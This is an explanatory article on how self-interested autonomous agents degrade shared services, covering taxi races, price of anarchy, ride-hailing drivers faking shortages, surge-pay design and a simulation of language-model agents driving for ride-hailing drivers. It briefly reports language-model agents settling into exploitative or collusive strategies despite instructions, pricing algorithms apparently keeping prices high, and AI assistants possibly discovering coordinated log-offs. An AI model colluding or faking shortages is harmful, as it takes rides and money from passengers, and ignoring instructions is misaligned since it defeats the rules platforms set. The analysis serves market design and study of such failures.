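# How self-interested autonomous agents can degrade a service they share, and which market rules prevent it

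## How individually sensible choices can spoil a shared service

A software agent is a program that chooses actions for its owner without asking about each one. Such programs already trade shares and set petrol prices, and companies have begun to let them drive cars, book tables and bid for jobs. Most are self-interested in the narrow sense that they pursue their owner's gain, whatever the effect on anyone else. An owner who pays for an agent can reasonably expect it to work for them.

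Trouble can start when many such agents use a shared service, meaning a system of limited capacity that many parties rely on, such as a ride-hailing platform, a road or a booking site. Capacity that one agent takes is unavailable to the others, and competition for it can slow the service down for everyone. Economists use the term external cost for harm that an action does to others and that the party taking the action does not bear. A driver deciding whether to join a crowded road considers the minutes they will lose in the queue, but not the few seconds they will add to the journey of everyone behind.

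These problems existed before software, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an owner can quickly and cheaply add more agents by copying a program, and that programs interact faster than people do.

### Five taxis and one request

Suppose five idle autonomous taxis, each with a different owner, see the same ride request. The request is worth 10 to whichever taxi arrives first and nothing to the rest. Driving there costs each taxi 1.9 in energy, wear and time, and all five are equally likely to arrive first. (The figures are illustrative and in arbitrary units.) This is a race, meaning a contest in which several agents spend resources to be first and only one gains.

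Each taxi's program compares the expected profit from going with that from staying put. If all five taxis go, each has a one in five chance of the fare, so it expects to earn 10/5 − 1.9 = 0.1. Staying put earns 0, so all five go. Together they collect one fare and pay for five journeys, which leaves 10 − 5 × 1.9 = 0.5. If only one taxi had gone, the total would have been 10 − 1.9 = 8.1, and the passenger would have had the same ride.

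| Taxis in the chase | Each expects | All together | Loss the newest chaser puts on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 4.3 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | −0.23 | −1.4 | 1.67 |

The last column shows the external cost. When the fifth taxi sets off, the other four each see their expected gain fall from 0.6 to 0.1, a combined loss of 2, while the newcomer gains 0.1. The newcomer's expected share of the fare comes entirely from the other taxis' shares, so the total falls by the cost of its journey. Each taxi after the first therefore lowers the total by 1.9, even though each one up to and including the fifth can expect a profit when it joins.

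A sixth taxi would stay away, because 10/6 − 1.9 is about −0.23. Taxis therefore stop joining the chase when there is almost nothing left to gain, regardless of how many the passenger needs.

When five taxis chase and any others rest, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. A chaser that stayed behind would get 0 instead of 0.1. In this example, each of the five does better by going than by staying, however many of the other four go, so there is no other equilibrium. The programs can reach this one without predicting or even noticing their rivals.

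Cheaper driving would help if there were only five taxis. In a city with plenty of idle taxis, however, halving the cost to 0.95 leads ten of them to set out, each expecting to gain 0.05, so the total gain is 0.5 again. The extra journeys use up the saving on each one. This matters for software, where one more attempt often uses almost no resources.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, found the same mechanism in ordinary product markets. Too many firms enter a market if each must pay a fixed cost to start, if prices stay above the cost of making one more unit, and if a newcomer causes existing firms to sell less, which they call business stealing. This contradicts what economists typically presume, that free entry is good. In a simple example, seven firms enter where three would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be best. Their example closest to the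 taxi chase is a cartel whose total sales stay the same however many firms belong to it. One firm would be enough, but firms keep entering until their set-up costs use up the entire profit.

### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

Game theorists have studied this kind of situation since 1973, when the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games. As defined in a University of Edinburgh lecture, a congestion game has a finite set of players, a finite set of resources, the combinations of resources open to each player, and a cost for each resource that depends only on how many players use it. Roads and network links are the usual examples of resources. The ride request works the same way, since its value to each taxi depends on how many taxis pursue it.

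Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, proved the same for a class of games in which crowding hurts some players more than others. In those games, players who switch to their best option one at a time may return to earlier combinations of choices before they settle.

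*Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (2014) recounts that the proof for Rosenthal's games rests on a potential function, a single quantity that every self-interested move changes in the same direction. For the taxis, one can build this function by adding up what each newcomer expected to gain at the moment of joining. The sum is 8.1 with one taxi, then 11.2, 12.63, 13.23 and 13.33 with two to five, and a sixth would lower it to 13.1. Self-interested choices therefore lead to five taxis, which maximises a sum that is of no use to any owner or passenger, whereas the total gain is highest with one taxi.

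Researchers measure how bad an equilibrium is with the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total outcome divided by the total outcome in the worst Nash equilibrium. For the taxis it is 8.1/0.5 = 16.2. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest does not reduce the total. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed the measure in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, for agents that share a network with no authority directing them. They counted delays instead of gains, so they divided the total in the worst equilibrium by the best achievable total.

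In the smallest case, two agents each have one unit of traffic to send, and there are two identical links. The best arrangement puts one agent on each link, so the busiest link has a load of 1. If each agent instead picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. Half the time both pick the same link, which then has a load of 2. The load on the busiest link therefore averages 1.5, compared with 1 in the best arrangement, so the price of anarchy is 3/2.

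The loss can be even smaller on roads. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, as the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports. An example from the economist Arthur Pigou reaches that limit. A thousand drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one minute and a narrow one that takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the journeys total 1,000 minutes. If the drivers split evenly between the roads, the total is 750. The price of anarchy has no upper limit where travel time can rise more steeply than a straight line. It can also grow without bound outside traffic, as in a game constructed in *Cities at Play* (2026), which models how people choose neighbourhoods.

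The ratio of 16.2 is large partly because the equilibrium total, 0.5, is so close to zero. With the same five taxis, a driving cost of 1 gives a ratio of 9/5 = 1.8, and a cost of 1.99 gives about 160. Between those two costs, the waste from the four needless journeys only rises from 4 to just under 8. The ratio also describes agents that have settled into an equilibrium, which real programs may not reach. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites experiments in which simple learning programs did considerably better than the theory of fully rational drivers predicts. The experiments used a well-known road network in which an extra road makes everybody slower. For a real service, the absolute loss in money or waiting time is usually more informative than the ratio.

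### Two changes of rules

The taxis waste their journeys because of the first-come, first-served rule. Market design means choosing such rules, which determine who gets what, at what price and in what order.

One alternative is dispatch, in which the platform assigns the request to a particular taxi before anyone drives. The other four have no reason to race, so there is only one journey and the total is 8.1. If the platform picks the nearest taxi, the passenger still gets a quick pick-up, the only benefit a race might have offered. But dispatch only works if the platform can track the taxis and every owner accepts its decisions.

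The other remedy leaves the taxis free to choose but charges each one that joins the chase. In the table, a lone chaser expects 8.1, while two chasers expect 3.1 each. Any charge between 3.1 and 8.1 therefore leaves exactly one taxi in the chase, because a lone taxi still profits but a second would make both trips unprofitable. With a charge of 4, the taxi keeps 4.1 and the platform receives 4, so the total is 8.1, as under dispatch. A charge of 1 only partly solves the problem, because three taxis still go and the total is 4.3. Mankiw and Whinston similarly recommend an entry tax, such as a licensing fee, for their overcrowded market. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) rates tolls on congested resources by the price of anarchy that remains once users pay them.

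The charge determines how many taxis go, but not which one. This hardly matters if the taxis can see who has already set off. If all five must decide at once, each may end up going at random, with a probability at which going and staying are equally good. At a charge of 4, that probability is about 27%. Nobody goes roughly one time in five, sometimes two or three do, and the total averages about 5.35. That is more than ten times the total without a charge, but still well below the total with dispatch.

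Telling the programs to hold back may not be enough, because restraint is much more tempting to abandon when it works than when it has failed. If four taxis hold back and leave the request to the fifth, each of the four could gain 3.1 by no longer holding back. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Warning the agents against collusion or telling them to behave fairly was often not enough. They could still settle into exploitative strategies when these benefited them and nothing in the environment enforced the instruction. This is a reason to consider a service's rules before its users' conduct, and some researchers would go further and have agents hand their choice to a mediator.

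### False signals, herding and three kinds of failure

Agents can also do harm through false signals, which are actions taken to make the market or other agents believe something untrue, such as a shortage that does not exist. Ride-hailing drivers have a motive to fake a shortage where the platform uses a surge price, a fare that rises when requests exceed available drivers. In the taxi example, one taxi might falsely announce that it is already at the passenger's door. If the other taxis believed the lie in time, it would spare them the journey. But after a few such announcements, no taxi would believe any of them, even an honest one that could have prevented the chase.

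Herding occurs when many agents make the same choice at once because they reason alike or see the same information, even if none of them means any harm. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar underlying models to power many AI agents, and warn that these agents would share biases and ways of failing. Five taxis with the same software and map, for example, will tend to wait on the same street corner, even if the next corner has passengers and no taxis.

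The same report sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In the report's demonstration, two language models, one trained on American driving conventions and one on Indian ones, had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One yielded to the right and the other to the left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

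The taxi chase is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, meaning an outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that could be better for some without being worse for others. If the taxis drew lots for the request, each would expect 8.1/5 = 1.62 instead of 0.1. The chase is not miscoordination, because that requires agents to have the same goal, which Hammond and colleagues define as preferring the same outcome. All five taxis want the request, but only one can win it, and each prefers to be the winner. If one company owned all five and had told each program to maximise the company's profit, the same chase would be miscoordination.

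The distinction matters because agents with one goal need only a message or a convention to coordinate. The authors expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems improve, whereas conflict may get worse with more capable agents. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* defines a price of stability, which can help tell the two problems apart. It compares the best achievable outcome with the best equilibrium, while the price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium. For the two agents on two links, the price of stability is 1 because one equilibrium matches the best achievable outcome, and they only have to find it. For the taxis it is 16.2, the same as the price of anarchy, because the bad equilibrium is the only one. Better communication will not help them unless it comes with a rule that changes the payoff from chasing.

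Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically because it harms customers. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up.

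Races are therefore a form of conflict, whether taxis are chasing a fare or trading firms are spending heavily to be microseconds ahead. False signals are also a form of conflict, made easier when one agent knows something the others do not. If several agents stage the signal together, it is also collusion. Herding can fall into different categories because the term describes how agents come to make the same choice, regardless of what they want. It produces miscoordination within one company's fleet and conflict between rival fleets.

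### When competition helps

Competition can work well in the taxi example if the same five taxis compete on the fare instead of racing. Each names the fare it would accept before anyone moves, and only the cheapest drives. The offers fall towards 1.9, the cost of the trip, so a passenger who would have paid 10 keeps close to 8.1. The total gain is the same as under dispatch, but most of it goes to the passenger, and there are no wasted journeys. An agreement among the taxis on price would do harm here, although they should still take turns rather than race.

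Mankiw and Whinston find that free entry brings in the right number of firms, apart from rounding to whole firms, if firms take the market price as given. Too few may enter when newcomers add variety that customers value. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* likewise identifies lower prices and more variety as the two benefits that can offset business stolen from existing stations. Competition does damage when agents spend real resources mainly to take gains from one another and users get neither a lower price nor a better service.

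The ten cases below come from ride-hailing, robotaxis, financial markets, blockchains, booking sites and experiments with language-model agents. Each is included because someone has measured or modelled the harm, or has tried or proposed a rule against it.

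## Ride-hailing drivers who create false shortages

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft charge a surge price when requests exceed available drivers, so that some passengers wait and more drivers come online. But the platform counts only drivers who have the app switched on. Drivers can create a false shortage by switching it off together, then switch it back on and collect the higher fare. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers were doing this at Reagan National Airport in Washington. The incentive comes from the pricing rule, so it would also apply to a program working for a car's owner.

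### How logging off raises the fare

Suppose ten requests arrive in each interval, and eight online drivers can each serve one. The platform sets the next fare at 10 × (1 + the unmet share of requests). Two of the ten requests go unmet, so the next fare is 12.

Now h of the drivers hide for one interval. Each misses a fare of 12, which costs the group 12h. The number of unmet requests rises from 2 to 2 + h, so the next fare is 12 + h. The hidden drivers then return, and all eight drivers earn h more per trip, or 8h in total for each interval the higher fare lasts. The group breaks even after 12h/8h = 1.5 intervals at the higher fare, however many drivers hide.

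If four drivers hide, the group gives up 48 and the fare rises to 16. If that fare lasts two intervals, passengers pay 64 more and the drivers gain 16 overall. Four people also lose their ride in the first interval. These figures assume that the higher fare puts nobody off; if some passengers give up, the drivers gain less. A platform that keeps a fixed percentage of every fare shares in the 16, so it may be slow to stop the practice unless passengers start to leave.

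The break-even point is a reason to update fares quickly. The group loses 4h if the platform recalculates after every interval, because the higher fare lasts for only one, but gains 4h if it recalculates after every two. More precisely, the result depends on how long the higher fare lasts compared with how long the drivers had to hide. A platform that counts the drivers online at a single moment every ten minutes lets them hide for one minute and profit for the next ten.

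Averaging would remove this advantage. If the fare depends on the average number of drivers online over the ten minutes, hiding for one minute has a tenth of the effect. The drivers in the example then lose 12 for every 8 they gain, whether the platform updates every minute or every hour. However, fares also respond more slowly to real shortages, and averaging is not enough if fares rise steeply. If the fare rose twice as fast with the unmet share, drivers would gain 16 for every 14 they lost.

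### One driver or one owner of many cars

A driver who hides alone gives up 12 and adds only 1 to each of their later fares, so the higher fare would have to last 12 intervals for them to break even. The other seven drivers gain just as much per trip without giving up anything. Each driver would therefore prefer that the others hide, which makes the scheme hard to sustain. An owner of several of the eight cars has less of this problem.

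| Cars with the same owner | Owner's loss from hiding one | Owner's gain per interval at the higher fare | Intervals to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

The same arithmetic applies to software drivers. The owner of a fleet needs nobody's agreement to take its cars offline, and none of the cars can refuse. A log-off by a single owner's fleet is a false signal, like an order that a trader places intending to cancel it, but it is not collusion. Programs with different owners could also time a joint log-off to the second, and AI assistants that read a platform's rules on behalf of individual drivers might discover the tactic. Whether any of them would do so is conjecture, because the evidence below comes from human drivers and mathematical models.

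False shortages seem more likely when outside companies supply the autonomous cars than when the platform owns them, because a platform's own fleet has no reason to deceive its algorithm. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers*, model a platform that owns and directs its autonomous cars, while human drivers choose where to wait for passengers. Such a platform might hide part of the demand from the human drivers, because doing so can sometimes increase its earnings.

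### When two drivers would both hide

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, studied the incentive in a game with two drivers and, on average, between one and two requests. Drivers who hide can return and accept a passenger at the higher fare before the algorithm reacts. Hiding therefore costs them nothing unless the other driver has stayed online and taken the only passenger. With a base fare of 10, a maximum surge fee of 5 and passengers who accept any fare, their formula gives these expected earnings:

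| Average requests | Each, if both stay online | The hider, if one hides | The other driver, if one hides | Each, if both hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 2.17 | 10.83 | 9 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 7.13 | 11.88 | 12 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 9.78 | 12.22 | 13.5 |

With 1.2 requests, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying online whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both hid. With 1.8, each does better by hiding whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. With 1.6, each does better by doing what the other does, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both stay online and one where both hide. A message between the drivers could then be enough to start a false shortage, so faster communication between programs would matter most in this case.

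Hiding becomes less attractive if passengers turn away from high fares. Schröder and colleagues therefore suggest better public transport, which gives passengers an alternative, and shared rides, which reduce the number of cars needed. They doubt that a cap on the surge fee would work, and warn that it could backfire where passengers are very sensitive to price. The table partly supports their doubt. Halving the maximum fee to 2.5 in the last row means that a driver who hides alone no longer gains, earning 8.89 instead of 9. But if both drivers hide, each earns 11.25, and one who stopped hiding would get only 11.11.

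In a simulation of 160 drivers at one location with two requests a minute, short, repeated fare spikes appeared even though demand was constant. The simulated drivers cooperate to maximise their joint income, so the result doesn't show how real drivers would come to cooperate. The spikes appeared even though fares responded instantly, which weakens the case for fast updates. Outside rush hour, the surge begins once fewer than 60 idle drivers are online, well before the cars run out, so spare drivers can hide without missing a trip, however fast fares update. A platform could start the surge later, but passengers would then more often have to wait for a distant car.

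### What the fare data can show

To look for such spikes, the researchers recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They isolated the surge fee by subtracting the ordinary cost of each trip, which varies with traffic. They then separated sudden price changes from slow ones and measured the size and frequency of the sudden ones.

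At Reagan National, the surge fee rose and fell repeatedly in the late evening, with no apparent relation to demand, measured by the number of seats on arriving planes. A similar pattern appeared at two places in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. It was often absent elsewhere, and Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surge activity. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) cites the study as documenting shortages at 137 locations, but 137 is the number of routes the study examined.

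Nobody outside Uber could see how many drivers were online, so the study infers the shortages from prices alone. The number of seats on planes is also only a rough guide to ride requests. Similar price spikes might appear if drivers, without coordinating, rushed towards each surge and left as it faded. Schröder and colleagues concede that the data do not directly show that drivers caused the surges in the six other places, but they consider it likely because those surges resemble the ones at Reagan National and because of the incentives in their model. This is a reasonable suspicion, but testing it would require the platforms' records of when drivers logged on and off.

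### Price floors, bonuses and freeze periods

Yu and colleagues (2023) modelled fares that depend on the number of drivers online. Wang and Fielbaum report that, in this model, it can be a Nash equilibrium for drivers to log off when fares are low and return after the surge, which makes fares rise and fall in cycles. They also report that a price floor removes the cycles.

The example of the eight drivers shows why a fare floor might help. If the fare can never fall below 15, the first three drivers to hide have no effect on it. Even if all eight hide, they give up 120 to raise the fare from 15 to 20, which earns them an extra 40 per interval. The higher fare must then last three intervals, instead of 1.5, for them to recover what they gave up. But passengers pay for this protection on every trip, since the fare would otherwise have been 12.

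*Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) models a platform that sets fares and drivers' pay knowing that drivers may hide. Wang and Fielbaum report that the model yields a condition under which collusion is unprofitable; the 1.5 intervals play that role in the example. A platform that knows the condition can try to set prices that meet it, instead of catching drivers afterwards.

Tripathy, Bai and Heese's *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* also studies groups that deactivate some of their members to trigger a surge. According to Wang and Fielbaum, its remedies are a bonus or a freeze period. In the example, the platform could pay a bonus to drivers who are online when it counts them. If a raised fare lasts two intervals, each hidden driver brings the group a net gain of 4, so a bonus of slightly more than 4 per driver removes the incentive to hide. For eight drivers,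 the platform would pay just over 32, about what they could have gained if all of them had hidden, but passengers would keep their rides.

A freeze period could keep drivers who log off from returning while the raised fare lasts. If h of the eight drivers hide, the remaining 8 − h would together earn (8 − h)(12 + h) per interval. This is less than the usual 96 for any h above zero, so the group would never gain by hiding, and the platform would not have to pay bonuses. However, the freeze would also penalise drivers who log off for an ordinary break, and it would be less effective where fares rise so steeply that a few cars can earn more than all eight.

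### Why drivers refuse short trips

Drivers can also exploit surge pricing while online by refusing some requests to wait for better-paid ones, which is called cherry-picking. Other drivers then receive more of the unwanted trips, and passengers may wait longer. Platforms often hide the destination until pick-up, but some drivers phone the passenger to ask, or they cancel on arrival.

*Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) traces part of the problem to multiplicative surge, which multiplies the driver's normal pay for the whole trip. Suppose a driver normally earns 1 per minute and a surge doubles this. The surge will end soon, so the driver has time to start only one trip at the higher rate. The driver can take a five-minute trip now or wait five minutes for a 30-minute trip. Taking the short trip earns 10, and half an hour of normal work afterwards earns another 30, for a total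 of 40. Waiting for the long trip earns 60 over the same 35 minutes, so the driver refuses the first passenger.

Additive surge pays the same extra amount for each trip, whatever its length. If short and long trips were equally common, an extra 17.5 per trip would cost the platform as much as doubling the pay. The driver would then earn 5 + 17.5 + 30 = 52.5 by taking the short trip and 30 + 17.5 = 47.5 by waiting, so the first passenger would get a ride.

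Garg and Nazerzadeh call pay incentive-compatible if drivers earn the most by accepting every request. Pay proportional to trip length is incentive-compatible when market conditions never change. When surges come and go, drivers can earn more by refusing short trips during a surge and, at other times, refusing long trips that may make them miss the next surge.

The remedy is to pay drivers m × τ + z × q(τ) for a trip that lasts τ. The first term pays for time, and the platform sets m and z separately for surge and normal periods. The term q(τ) is the probability that a trip that starts in one kind of period ends in the other. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them an hour, a trip that starts in a surge has a 27% chance of ending outside one if it lasts five minutes, 65% if it lasts 20 minutes and 79% if it lasts an hour. Because this chance levels off and never exceeds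 80%, a fixed extra payment comes close to the ideal for all but the shortest trips.

Additive surge pay is not always better than multiplicative pay, which can work well when a surge lasts most of the day because conditions hardly change during a trip. If drivers earn far more during surges than at other times, no payment rule in the model leads them to accept every trip outside a surge.

The researchers, one of whom worked at Uber, tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas. They compared each driver's earnings over 90 minutes with those of another driver who had been free nearby. Under RideAustin's multiplicative surge, only long trips became more valuable as the surge increased. When the researchers recalculated the payments with additive surge, keeping total spending the same at each surge level, short trips became worth about $15 an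 hour more when the surge was high. The calculation assumes that drivers would behave the same way under additive surge, which the researchers did not test in an experiment. Uber had already begun moving to additive surge when they reported these results, but that change does not address joint log-offs. The researchers' model follows one driver who takes the surge as given, so it does not cover drivers who create a surge by logging off together.

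### Fares that make every dispatch worth accepting

Drivers may also refuse a trip because they expect fares to rise soon or because the trip ends in a quiet suburb. Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018), in *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, designed fares that take both into account. The platform plans ahead for a fixed period and works out how much an extra driver would add to the total benefit, meaning the value of all rides to passengers minus the drivers' costs, at each place and time. The fare is then

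value of an extra driver at the start − value of an extra driver at the destination on arrival + cost of the trip.

A driver the platform sends to a quiet suburb therefore receives more, to make up for the poor prospects there. Fares for trips from a stadium rise before the crowd comes out.

In one example, three drivers are near a stadium ten minutes before the Super Bowl ends. A platform that considers only current requests sends them away on cheap trips, and the total benefit is at most 25. A driver who accepts such a trip earns at most 5, but one who refuses and waits for the game to end could earn 25. With the planned fares, all three drivers are at the stadium when the game ends. Each earns 50 after costs, and the total benefit exceeds 200.

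If one driver ignores the plan and stays elsewhere, the platform recalculates. An extra driver at the stadium is now worth 70, and one at a nearby destination is worth −5, because there is no work left there and leaving early has a cost. Driving between the two costs 10, so the fare rises from 75 to 85 (70 + 5 + 10). The drivers who followed the plan earn the higher fare, while the one who stayed away loses 10 from then on.

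Accepting every dispatch is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. No driver gains by refusing, whatever has happened so far, as long as the others accept from then on. This is weaker than guaranteeing that accepting is best whatever the others do. Ma and colleagues prove that no mechanism can provide the stronger guarantee while also maximising the total benefit, never charging passengers more than a ride is worth to them, covering its payments to drivers and treating people in the same position equally.

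The result also assumes that the platform knows all requests and available drivers over the planning period, and what each ride is worth to the passenger. It assumes too that passengers do not wait, and that drivers have equal costs, stay until the end and do not care where they finish. Real platforms have to forecast much of this, and a wrong forecast could again make it worthwhile for drivers to refuse rides.

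Even with perfect information, the equilibrium prevents a driver acting alone from profiting by creating a shortage, but an owner of several cars can still do so. Suppose there are two cars and two passengers who want the same trip, one willing to pay up to 100 and the other up to 20, and the trip costs 5 to provide. With both cars available, a third car would add no value, so the fare is 5 and neither car makes a profit. If one car leaves the platform beforehand, an extra car would add 15 in value, so the fare rises to 20. An owner of both cars gains 15 by keeping one at home, and the passenger willing to pay 20 goes without a ride that would have cost 5 to provide.

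## AI agents that decide for ride-hailing drivers

Drivers can exploit a platform's rules only if they know them, and most drivers have to guess. The European Union has adopted a directive that requires platforms to explain in plain language how their software assigns work and sets pay. A driver could give that explanation to a language model and let it decide which requests to take and where to wait. Wang and Fielbaum simulated a ride-hailing service whose drivers do this. They studied rebalancing, in which a platform moves idle vehicles to places where it expects requests or is failing to serve them.

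In a simulation of Manhattan, the agents often ignored the platform's instructions. Under one of two rebalancing policies, this left drivers, passengers and the platform all better off than if every driver had obeyed. But in a smaller model of the same service, the agents usually left more passengers without a ride.

### Two test beds and a driver's decisions

The small model has ten drivers and three zones in a line: a residential area, a middle zone and a business district. Its 179 requests mostly run towards the business district in the morning and back in the evening. The large model uses Manhattan's road network, divided into 29 hexagonal zones, with 500 drivers who stay online from 4 a.m. until midnight. Its 52,461 requests come from taxi records for Wednesday 23 March 2016.

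An idle driver can stay put or drive to another zone at their own expense. Drivers can accept or reject passenger requests. The platform also sends rebalancing offers, which pay a driver to go to a particular zone. A driver who declines one can stay or drive somewhere else.

In Manhattan, a driver who accepts a paid offer to move to another zone cannot take a passenger until they arrive, but a driver who moves without an offer can pick someone up on the way. In a sample prompt, driving 2.11 km to a neighbouring zone would cost the driver $0.49, and an offer to go there would pay $3.34. An average trip leaves the driver about $11.70 after the platform's 30% commission, so a driver who is likely to meet a passenger on the way may do better without the offer.

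For each decision, a language model receives a description of the market and the driver's last half-hour, and is told to maximise the driver's own net income. All the agents in Manhattan use Jev, a cheap language model from TypeSafe AI that gives each option a probability, and the driver takes the most probable one. In the small model, Wang and Fielbaum also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, which reasons before it answers.

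They ran each rebalancing policy twice, once with its rules hidden from the agents and once with them disclosed. The disclosed rules are six paragraphs of plain language, and only the last, on rebalancing, differs between policies. Agents without the rules see the same fares, requests and idle drivers but have to infer how the platform uses them. Both models answered every question correctly in a multiple-choice test on the rules. All runs are compared with a fleet of compliant drivers, who accept every request and offer and never move on their own.

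### How the two rebalancing policies work

The reactive policy responds to requests that the platform has already lost. In Manhattan, the platform counts these requests in each zone every ten minutes, along with the drivers now available. It then chooses how many drivers x(o,d) to send from each zone o to each zone d, so as to

minimise the sum of t(o,d) × x(o,d),

where t(o,d) is the travel time. It cannot send more drivers from a zone than are available there, or more drivers to a zone than it lost requests. Within those limits, it must cover as many lost requests as it can.

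Suppose a theatre district has lost four ride requests. Two idle drivers are there, and five more are six minutes away. The platform counts the two local drivers as cover for two of the requests, without paying them, and sends offers to two of the five drivers farther away. It would send those offers even if the audience had gone home and no more requests were likely, because its objective includes neither future requests nor money.

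The anticipatory policy starts from a forecast, which in Manhattan is the average demand at the same time on seven earlier weekdays. The platform looks half an hour ahead in six intervals of five minutes. It takes into account where drivers are and when busy ones will become free, and plans both passenger trips and rebalancing moves so as to

maximise the sum of (commission per trip × trips − payment per move × moves)

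over all routes and intervals. The plan cannot include more trips than the forecast contains or use more drivers than each zone will have. The platform sends offers only for the first interval, then plans again ten minutes later with new information.

If the platform expects three more requests in the theatre district and has two drivers there, it needs one more driver to serve them all. The platform earns a $5 commission per trip and pays a driver $3 to move, so offering one driver the payment earns it an extra $2. A second offer would cost $3 and bring in nothing, so the platform sends only one.

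With compliant drivers in Manhattan, the two policies earn the platform almost the same, but they treat everyone else differently:

| Compliant drivers, per day | Reactive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Platform profit | $136,500 | $136,600 |
| Requests served | 57.8% | 51.2% |
| Net income per driver | $592 | $520 |
| Offers accepted | 2,508 | 1,016 |
| Average payment per offer | $6.20 | $3.20 |

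The platform's commission on an average trip is about $5, so an average reactive offer must lead to more than one extra trip to pay for itself. An average anticipatory offer can pay for itself with fewer.

### What disclosure changed in Manhattan

Agents that could not see the rules declined about 80% of rebalancing offers under either policy. Once they could read them, they declined about 25%. The table shows what this did to the platform's daily accounts, in rounded figures:

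| Policy | Drivers | Commission | Payments for moves | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Compliant | $152,100 | $15,600 | $136,500 |
| Reactive | Agents, rules hidden | $156,000 | $8,000 | $148,000 |
| Reactive | Agents, rules disclosed | $154,100 | $11,400 | $142,600 |
| Anticipatory | Compliant | $139,900 | $3,300 | $136,600 |
| Anticipatory | Agents, rules hidden | $153,000 | $2,100 | $151,000 |
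| Anticipatory | Agents, rules disclosed | $154,000 | $2,700 | $151,300 |

Disclosing the rules reduced profit under the reactive policy by 3.7%. While the rules were hidden, agents turned down most offers but made about 930 unpaid moves a day that matched the platform's plan, so the platform got much of its rebalancing free. After disclosure, agents accepted offers instead of making about 650 of those moves unpaid, and the platform had to pay for them.

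The extra payments brought in no extra commission. Almost half went out after 8 p.m., because many requests are lost during the evening peak and the reactive policy keeps sending drivers to where those requests were. By the time the drivers arrive, few new passengers are waiting.

The drivers lost money too. Together they received about $3,400 a day more for moving, but total fares fell by $6,600, and the drivers' share of that loss was about $4,600. Each driver was $2.80 a day worse off, or about 0.5%.

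Under the anticipatory policy, profit rose by 0.2% after disclosure, which is too small a change to mean much in a simulation of a single day. Disclosure did not hurt the platform because it makes few offers and pays little for them. Replacing compliant drivers with self-interested agents had a larger effect, raising driver income, platform profit and the number of passengers served by about 10–12% each, with or without disclosure.

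Those gains partly reflect a low starting point. When all drivers are agents that know the rules, the reactive policy still serves 1.0 percentage point more of requests than the anticipatory policy, and drivers earn 2.6% more. That is roughly $15 per driver, or $7,700 a day across the fleet. The anticipatory policy earns the platform $8,700 more, so most of the platform's advantage is money that drivers would otherwise have received. A platform would choose the anticipatory policy, but drivers and passengers would slightly prefer the reactive one.

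### Why agents serve extra passengers under one policy

The anticipatory plan leaves many drivers waiting in quiet zones. Between 6 p.m. and midnight, the share of compliant drivers who have been waiting for more than half an hour rises from about 15% to about 40%, although there are still plenty of requests elsewhere. In the mixed fleets that Wang and Fielbaum also tested, fewer than 10% of the drivers with agents had been waiting that long at any point in the evening.

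The platform leaves these drivers where they are because it considers only its commission. Suppose that driving 3 km to a busier zone would give a driver an even chance of one extra trip. At the study's prices, the platform would have to offer the driver at least $3.24 to move, but it expects only about $2.50 in commission, so it makes no offer. The driver expects about $6 in fares and the drive costs $0.69, so the driver has good reason to go. If the trip comes, a passenger gets a ride and the platform earns its commission without paying for the move.

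Under the reactive policy, the platform has already paid idle drivers to spread out. From 8 a.m., no more than 8% of drivers are waiting over half an hour. A driver who moves to a busy zone will often pick up a passenger another driver would have served. Wang and Fielbaum estimate that each unpaid move adds 0.13 to 0.27 trips to the whole market under the reactive policy and 0.82 to 1.40 under the anticipatory one. Moves under the reactive policy are therefore more like the chase for a single ride request, in which a newcomer gains at the expense of the taxis already on their way.

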